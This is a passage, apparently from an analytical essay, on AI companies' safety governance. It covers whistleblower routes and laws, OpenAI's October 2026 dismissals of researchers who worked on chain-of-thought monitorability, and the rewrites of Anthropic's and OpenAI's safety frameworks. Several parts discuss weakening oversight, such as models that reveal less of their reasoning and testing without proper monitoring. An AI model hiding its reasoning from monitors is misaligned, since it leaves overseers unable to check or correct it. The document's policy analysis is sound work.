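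Each new safety leader has to learn which tests the predecessor distrusted, which promises the company made and which executives will listen. They can't hold anyone to a promise they don't know about, and a former employee told Obsolete that even from inside OpenAI, "I could never really tell what we had promised". New leaders can still be better than the old ones, and OpenAI defended the advisory group's one-year terms as a way to combine continuity with fresh perspectives.

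Executives can also strengthen a safety team by appointing someone whom the research leaders already respect, and Anthropic's transfer of senior technical leaders may have that effect. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only member of Superalignment with enough political capital to win its argument for chips, so a successor with the same title and formal powers might still have lost.

### What an outsider can look for

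Departures get the most attention but are hard to interpret. People leave for many reasons, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* acknowledges, and a company that is strengthening its safety work may replace a weak leader. Outsiders can learn more by asking who took over each of the old team's duties. When a company closes a team, the team's work may well survive if the company names a new owner for its tests, computing budget and unfinished promises, but outsiders should worry if the company says only that safety is everyone's responsibility.

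Formal powers are another sign of whether executives are strengthening or weakening safety work. OpenAI's head of safety lost some independence in July, when her teams were placed under the research organization. Writing the veto from the September training guidelines into binding rules would make up for much of that loss, at least during training.

Outsiders can check Chen's promise of earlier influence for safety staff against the safety reports, or system cards, that companies usually publish with new models. If safety staff do join earlier, these reports should describe more faults that staff found and corrected during training. The reports could also state when testing began, when the developers finished the final version and when the model launched. Late or missing reports are a bad sign. In early 2025 OpenAI released its research tool Deep Research weeks before publishing the safety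 report on it. The company also released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

Spending figures help only if the company defines safety work the same way each year, since it can double its reported safety share by relabelling work it already does. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job run on their chips, including the model, data and user, and publish audited totals. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of computing power to 20% when a company slows down. Such totals could show outsiders whether new money for safety came from capability research or from the share used to serve customers.

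Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people to safety work will be easier to judge after January, when training of its next model is due to start. If those people return to their old teams then, the transfer will have lasted about as long as the delay.

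## What happens to staff who keep objecting?

If the researcher in the invented case loses the argument and the model launches, she can still show the board her six bad runs, report confidentially that the company broke its own policy, talk to outside experts or a regulator, speak publicly, resign, or organise with her colleagues. Most of these steps bring in people with more power to help her, but most also give the company more reason to dismiss her.

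Real employees have been in a similar position. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 20 House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman in October 2026 about two OpenAI employees. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, the two had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. The lawmakers, who took this account from the New York Times, complained that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from them in August.

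### The board and the confidential report

An employee who writes to the directors reaches the people who can overrule the chief executive, but she also bypasses everyone who decides her pay.

After what he considered a major security incident, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, gave the board a memo arguing that the company needed to protect its secrets better against espionage, especially by China. He says human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing it, according to a quote in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI has said that his security concerns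 didn't lead to his dismissal, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

A confidential report carries less risk, and Anthropic has published an unusually specific procedure for one. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can report possible breaches anonymously. Several people receive the reports, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, which makes it harder for that officer to bury a complaint. The board gets an update every quarter. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate. It limits its use of non-disparagement clauses, which forbid someone to criticise a company, so that they don't stop people from raising safety concerns.

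Anthropic sets out the practical details in a separate noncompliance policy, which it updated in March 2026. According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, staff file reports through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. AIWI reads the policy as also allowing reports from research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models.

Anonymity offers little protection when only one person could have written the complaint. In the invented case, perhaps three people have seen the six bad runs, and two of them want to launch, so a complaint would probably be traced to the third. Anthropic's promise to give at least 200 employees the unredacted Risk Report helps, perhaps unintentionally, because any of them could have written a complaint based on it.

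The procedure also covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. If the RSO and the chief executive read the researcher's objection, disagreed with it and signed the Risk Report, they probably followed the policy, and she has no breach to report. She can use the channel to report a skipped step but not a bad decision. AIWI notes that other kinds of misconduct fall under policies that Anthropic hadn't published.

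OpenAI's route is broader but less specific. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the company pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" when current and former staff criticised it in June 2024. OpenAI has since published a general policy on raising concerns, and its Preparedness Framework allows any employee to use that policy to report a breach of the framework or a problem with how the company carries it out. In the framework, OpenAI promises to investigate such reports, but it doesn't name a recipient outside the usual chain of management or commit to updating the board regularly.

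Google's code of conduct covers Google DeepMind's staff and prohibits retaliation against anyone who reports a possible breach of the code, company policy or the law. A breach of DeepMind's safety framework might count as a breach of company policy. But Google wrote the code to cover workplace problems of every kind, and an investigator used to expenses and harassment cases may not know how to assess a complaint based on six strange test runs.

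### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws in the United States mostly protect people who report crimes and other violations. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that AI researchers often worry about things no law forbids yet.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly closes this gap. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at a frontier developer. Such an employee can report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the statute. She can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her own manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. She doesn't have to be right,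 but needs reasonable cause for her belief. The company may not punish her for the report or use a contract to prevent it.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. Some of the promises in Anthropic's policy are therefore now legal duties for its competitors too.

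The statute doesn't cover a product engineer who discovers a danger if managing such risks isn't part of her job. The danger also has to reach roughly the threshold in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The researcher in the invented case would struggle to show that six unexplained runs point to a danger near that scale, partly because the company refused her the two weeks she needed to explain them. The list of people she can tell doesn't include journalists or independent evaluators.

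In the European Union, the general law protecting whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, former workers and job applicants as well as employees, and they can go to the authorities without first complaining internally. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. If the employer then punishes them, it has to prove that it had other, justified reasons. But not every danger is a breach of the Act, and the law may not help someone in San Francisco with an American contract. British law, which covers Google DeepMind's London staff, protects workers who disclose a likely danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

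The United States has no federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It would protect reports of violations of federal law, of security weak enough to let someone steal AI technology, and of a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The last matters most to safety staff, because a company can ignore a danger without breaking any existing law. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to the office of one of its authors, quoted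 in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Whistleblowers in California could gain or lose from that, depending on what Congress keeps.

Reporting to Congress isn't safe either, if allegations against Meta are true. Six people gave the Senate information about child safety at the company for a hearing in September 2025, four of them anonymously. In July 2026, Senator Grassley's office received a letter alleging that Meta had dismissed two of those four for cooperating, according to EIN Presswire's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026). Grassley asked Meta to respond if it disagreed.

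### Speaking publicly and leaving

For years, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later spoke about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, refused to sign when he left in April 2024. Sayidali and colleagues value the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and *OpenAI Exodus* puts it at 85% of his family's net worth.

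After Vox published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anybody's vested equity and released former employees from most of the promises. In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint alleging that OpenAI's severance, nondisclosure and employee agreements were illegal. Senators then asked Altman about the agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Press coverage changed the policy within days, while the law had offered Kokotajlo very little. He could afford to risk the money, or was at least willing to, but nobody knows how many people signed and said nothing.

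Current staff can often express alarm in public as long as they don't reveal inside information. While working at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. OpenAI's Tomek Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so, as quoted by thezvi. This freedom depends mainly on the company's tolerance. It is least useful to employees with strong evidence, because the test results that would convince the public are confidential.

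Staff who resign can no longer be fired, and their warnings can attract enormous attention. Jacob Coxon's thread announcing his resignation from Anthropic drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Senators Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders, who rarely agree, both called for action in response. The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* described the political reaction as broader than the one to earlier employee warnings. A month later, Coxon testified to the New York City Council, which was considering giving whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law, according to The Indian Express's *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*.

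Coxon had worked on pretraining, not safety, and had left OpenAI for Anthropic only in July. His resignation owed much of its force to Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing advanced models. Both stayed at the company and backed him under their own names. Without their support, his claims about how Anthropic's leaders really felt might have faded quickly.

Someone who resigns also loses access to the next model's test results, so her knowledge is soon out of date. Her confidentiality agreement usually remains in force, as Kokotajlo's did. The company loses one of the people most likely to object next time. Resigning may still be the right choice if the company ignores her objections, but it is most effective the first time, and probably more effective the more senior she is in her field.

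### Acting together

A group is harder to punish than one person. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a letter reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. The signatories asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements over risks, create an anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts, and support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. This last request goes much further than the others because it would let an employee decide that the other routes had failed and then publish confidential information. Companies have moved toward the first two requests but haven't generally accepted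 the last.

Staff have more influence when the company can't do without them. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and he was back within days. But they were supporting their chief executive, and the safety staff who oppose one are a much smaller group. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that pressure from staff and the public still works surprisingly well, because many people in these companies want to do right and executives fear that employees will decide they work for the bad guys. One of his examples is a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. The bill would have made it hard for the government to halt a dangerous training run. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft, but the change it described didn't affect the rules for halting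 a run. Wiblin urged Anthropic's staff to object to those rules too.

American labour law protects employees who act together over their own pay and working conditions, but it may not cover a joint protest about a product's danger to the public. Signing a popular letter also doesn't protect anyone from dismissal on other grounds. OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, who had helped to popularise the word "pacing", about two months after 394 of her colleagues signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

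### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Wang, Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model's chain of thought, and had led a well-known paper on the subject before they joined. Both helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, gives the background. Over the summer, people at several companies were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer while writing less of that reasoning down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel that included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and then wrote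 a similar proposal with colleagues. He says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it.

OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the break-in, and METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He had argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

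On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak and asked the three, among others, to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

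OpenAI suspected Greenblatt of leaking, but Korbak's job required him to talk to Greenblatt. A message from Korbak to Greenblatt could have been a breach, ordinary work, or ordinary work that went too far. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to The Information.

The three researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when, and gave him nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had received access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within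 minutes.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source for The Information's article, which they say damaged their own effort to get companies to agree on limits. They admit that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak worked on it, and say he tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time. Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models. Scripps News reports that Balesni thinks all three lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

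**OpenAI's account.** On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The Indian Express (2026) published their statement in full. They wrote that the investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the three described in their letter, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They also said OpenAI is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account in itself.

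The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations, including by setting clear rules on how employees may work with outsiders. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. thezvi observed that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it was true.

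OpenAI hasn't disclosed what information the three mishandled, which rule each broke, who received the information or what the further breach of trust was. It also hasn't made clear whether it told the researchers about that breach. They mention rumours about a shared memo written for the board and say nobody at OpenAI ever raised it with them. Nobody has publicly established who leaked to The Information.

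The 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI many of these questions in their letter of 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Constantin reports that they wanted answers by 13 November.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, which partly meets the first request. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the three researchers consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access. If employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contact assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be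 enough* (2026). This gives staff a clearer rule, but it also means those employees can't discuss a concern with Apollo's assessors in confidence.

### Telling a justified dismissal from a retaliatory one

OpenAI has real secrets to protect. Two weeks after the dismissals, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding an audio recorder in a room where executives met. Employees had been warning management and the board about weak internal security since before ChatGPT came out, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. Safety staff have their own reason to want model designs kept secret, because a competitor may copy a technique that makes models stronger and harder to monitor. Even Anthropic, which now asks its employees to share information with METR, makes an exception for model architectures because they are so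 likely to leak.

A company may also have decent reasons not to explain a dismissal, such as protecting the privacy of the people involved, avoiding a lawsuit, or not repeating a leaked secret. But colleagues then have to guess what the offence was, and cautious ones will avoid anything that resembles it. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. If that is true, the dismissals have made OpenAI's safety work worse, even if each was fully justified.

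Outsiders can infer little from the silence itself. If employers with good reasons for a dismissal keep them private 80% of the time, and retaliating employers stay silent 95% of the time, someone who starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely should raise the chance of retaliation only to 54%. Wiblin puts more weight on the fact that OpenAI gave three people three different reasons in simultaneous meetings, which he thinks makes the reasons look like pretexts. That is stronger evidence than silence, but one leak inquiry can also uncover three different offences, and a security team may hold meetings at the same time so that nobody can warn the others.

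It would help to see the rule each person broke, with a date showing that it already existed. The "clear policies" in OpenAI's statement are hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of policies still being written, and a dated document could show who is right. It would also help if an independent person could read the messages and judge whether they contained secrets. Any evidence that would have proved or disproved OpenAI's suspicion may have been lost with the disappearing messages.

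A company can use a genuine offence as an excuse to get rid of a critic, so evidence of a breach wouldn't settle the matter. The test is whether OpenAI would have dismissed a less critical employee who had done the same thing. SB 53 has a similar test. An employee first has to show that her protected report contributed to the dismissal, and the company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other staff who messaged outsiders on Signal or opened emails they shouldn't have. The three would have a much stronger case if those staff kept their jobs, while OpenAI's account would be much more credible if it had dismissed people for similar conduct even though they had never criticised it.

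It would also matter who started the inquiry into the three researchers and who made the final decision, since people they had criticised might have had other motives. An earlier case at OpenAI raises the same questions. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. It said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues comment that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

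SB 53 might not protect the three even if their account is entirely correct. Their warnings to managers could count as protected reports if they concerned a catastrophic risk. OpenAI had assigned the three to work with outside investigators, but their conversations with Greenblatt and METR probably wouldn't count, because the statute doesn't list outside evaluators as recipients of protected reports.

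## Why do companies change the limits they set themselves?

An employee can report a breach only if her company has broken a rule, and the company can rewrite its rules. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the best-known rule in the industry, its promise to stop training or releasing models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptable. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework. Both companies said they had learned from experience, which is partly true, but both also had a strong reason to want different rules.

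### Promises that become expensive

Economists call the problem time inconsistency. A plan that is sensible to announce may no longer be sensible when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who made the idea famous in 1977, gave the example of a government that announces it will never build dams on a flood plain because it wants to keep people from living there. People build houses there anyway, because everybody can foresee that once the houses exist, protecting them will be better than letting them flood.

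An AI company that pledges to pause gains trust and attracts recruits straight away, while the pause is still hypothetical. By the time the pause falls due, the company already has those benefits and pausing would only set it back, so it has less reason to keep the pledge.

Take an invented company that has pledged to pause if its models become too dangerous. Breaking the pledge would cost it 3 units, in lost trust and angry staff. Pausing costs 1 if its rivals pause too and 5 if they don't, because they then take its customers. If p is the probability that the rivals pause, the expected cost of pausing is

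1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

The company keeps its pledge only if pausing costs less than 3, which requires p to be above one half. At p = 0.7 pausing costs 2.2, so the company pauses, but at p = 0.3 it costs 3.8 and the company carries on. The danger affects this calculation only to the extent that the company's leaders count harm to other people as a cost of their own.

If the penalty for breaking the pledge rises to 6, the company will pause whatever it expects its rivals to do, because it never loses more than 5 by pausing. If its rivals face the same penalty, every company pauses and loses only 1. A heavy penalty can therefore leave every company better off than a light one, but a company that accepts it alone may lose 5.

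The penalty has to apply to rewriting the pledge as well as breaking it. Suppose people forgive an open change more readily than a breach, so the penalty for rewriting is only 2. The company then never incurs the penalty of 6 for breaking the pledge. It rewrites the pledge whenever 5 − 4p is more than 2, that is, when p is below three quarters.

### What Anthropic had promised

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Most models needed only ASL-2 safeguards, but a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make biological weapons needed ASL-3.

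If Anthropic couldn't provide ASL-3 protection immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those measures fell short, Anthropic would withdraw the model from the public or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security met the standard. Anthropic expected to need these last resorts rarely, if ever.

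A footnote in the policy also allowed an exception. If another developer passed one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would then be adding little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge how high the total risk was and press the US government to act. The 2023 version had allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course to cause a global catastrophe, as Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). Anthropic broadened the exception in 2024.

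METR, which proposed such policies, had recommended an escape clause from the start. Its version required a company using the clause to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) also warned that voluntary commitments probably wouldn't be enough to contain the risks.

### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic said that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic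 Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix adds promises that depend on where its competitors stand.

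| Situation | What Anthropic promises or recommends | What follows if it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever rivals do | Keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3; publish Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals | It reports the change or the missed goal |
| If the whole industry acted | Every developer makes a strong case that its most capable models are safe, even against spies backed by a major state | It describes the gap and argues for regulation |
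| Anthropic clearly leads with a "highly capable" model | Make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk | It delays until it can, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model has shown strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures | It delays until it can |
| A rival has a much better safeguard at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | It need not delay |

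A "highly capable" model here meant one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The promises to delay don't cover a close race against a careless rival, which is when people would most want a delay. In the terms of the invented example, Anthropic kept its promise for cases where rivals are already being careful or are too far behind to matter, and dropped it for cases where p is low. The company would probably want to keep the remaining promises anyway, which makes them more believable but also means they restrain it very little.

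Commitments to delay are also hard to trigger. Before its commitment applies, Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, or "strong evidence" that every competitor that will have one is safe. It concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell. Companies keep their best models secret for months, and under this wording, uncertainty about those models counts against a delay.

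After complaints that the text was unclear, Anthropic added in April that it might pause in other circumstances. In the July version, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This only states an attitude, so nobody could show that Anthropic had breached it.

### The case for the change

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later. When many people told him they accepted the new policy with sadness, he replied that he was excited about it.

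One of Karnofsky's reasons for the change was that he saw no way to meet the old policy's security requirements in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. The later safety levels, ASL-4 and above, were widely understood to require protection against hackers working for governments, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that meeting the strictest of its security standards was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

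He also thought the policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop, with little benefit to the public that he could see. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

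This is a serious admission from someone who worked on those assessments. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of the old thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Removing the consequences of a bad result relieves the pressure on the people who assess the model, but Anthropic could also have relieved it by letting somebody with no stake in the answer decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky wants outside review of the Risk Reports, but he warns that reviewers without conflicts of interest are hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees have many friends in AI safety and could be major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviews.

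Karnofsky's best-supported argument concerns the "grey zone", where a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. The original plan assumed that a model would cross a visible line and that the company could then use the proof to persuade governments. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of helping someone build a weapon was low. More than nine months later, after a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in this zone would have little evidence to show the public. Karnofsky expected it to look deluded and its competitors to find it easier to raise money and recruit.

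He thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic got much better at blocking requests for help with biological weapons because teams across the company knew that this was a public goal backed by its leaders. He thinks the later safety levels were so daunting that staff could only try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope the deadline was far off.

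Karnofsky also wrote that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. By the end of the year, both OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped large parts of their work without waiting for rivals. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new advanced models in November and delayed its next training run, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Amodei described the delays as costly. These stops were much shorter than the ones Karnofsky had in mind, and few of them had anything to do with a threshold. They support his doubts about written pledges, but they also show that a company can withstand a pause of several weeks while its competitors continue, which Kaplan's remark in February left out.

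### The charge of broken promises

In his reply, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Thezvi accepts that a company shouldn't pause for no good reason just because it once said it would, and he thanks Anthropic for admitting the change before it had to. He still considers the rewrite a broken promise, and writes that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He says people had relied on the old policy, and that Anthropic has made it harder for anyone to trust such policies in future.

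Anthropic says in its defence that it always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the policy's text confirms this. But in the comments on Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold Anthropic to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whom he had found clear and consistent. Evan Hubinger, who had defended the policy in public, replied that he had said only that it made clear where the lines were, not that the lines would never move. Habryka objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can delete the commitment whenever it likes.

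Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to believe Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that". But when another commenter said that people had made career decisions because of the promise, he was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. A third commenter complained that hardly anyone had mentioned that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his marriage, stood to become extremely rich when Anthropic sold shares to the public.

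Anthropic changed the policy through its general power to amend it and didn't use the escape clause, so the clause doesn't settle the argument in Anthropic's favour. The clause applied only if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic stated that no careful developer had yet faced such a situation. As thezvi points out, Anthropic used to say it might follow a careless company across the line and is now willing to cross it first.

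The timing also counts against the company. Karnofsky started pushing for the change in February 2025. Anthropic published revised versions of the old policy that March and May, and the May version still opened with the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The change was still only a proposal then, and thezvi reports that the board approved the rewrite only shortly before publication. But outsiders who read the policy in those months didn't know that the person working hardest on it thought its central promise was a mistake.

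Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive as they studied it. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because openly breaking its earlier pledge would have badly damaged its reputation, while admitting to high risk in a Risk Report and justifying the release anyway won't cause the same outcry. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports. They criticise Anthropic for not promising more of what it could do alone, such as setting a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring board approval for models above a certain capability.

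They were persuaded mostly by comparing Anthropic's three options. It could have honoured the pledge and fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge but used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the pledge openly and offer something in return, which they prefer. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they felt little had been lost. They also value the Risk Reports and note that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place.

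Their comparison is persuasive if the pledge was worthless, but Karnofsky's own account suggests that it wasn't. The prospect of having to stop put people under pressure, and some of that pressure led them to build safeguards. It is unclear whether embarrassment over a missed goal will motivate as much of this work, but the early results are encouraging. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company set out to build an internal system at least as good as all its paid outside testers at finding ways round its weapons safeguards. It finished in October, almost three months early. But the company had been moderately confident of success from the beginning, and a goal that would delay a launch will be a harder test.

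Williams and Freund also argued that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should campaign harder for laws that bind everyone. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. In November, Amodei outlined possible legislation that would include limits on the pace of development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company has also set a deadline for a fuller policy proposal on pace.

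### OpenAI's exception and its rewrite

OpenAI's limits include an exception that lets the company lower its safeguards after a careless rival releases a system, as long as they stay more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI's clause is tighter than Anthropic's old footnote in one useful way, because OpenAI has to wait for an actual release, which anyone can see, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a belief that a rival was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI also accepted a minimum level of protection, though the least careful company sets it. If four developers had OpenAI's clause and a fifth released a powerful model with almost no protection, the clause would let each of the four reduce its protections to just above the fifth's. Each could argue that its own reduction added little to the existing danger.

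In August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its whole Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds largely written in 2023. The update came later than OpenAI had planned, since its model Astra might already have reached the Critical level. The people drafting the new rules therefore knew which model the rules would affect first and roughly what OpenAI would lose under a strict version.

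Even so, most of the changes OpenAI described would make its limits stricter. It promised more monitoring during development, earlier safeguards, and tougher safeguards for large reinforcement learning runs. The definition of Critical hacking ability is the most revealing part of any new framework, because if OpenAI sets the threshold high enough that Astra clearly falls short, it could end the remaining restrictions without making anything safer.

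### Who can change the rules

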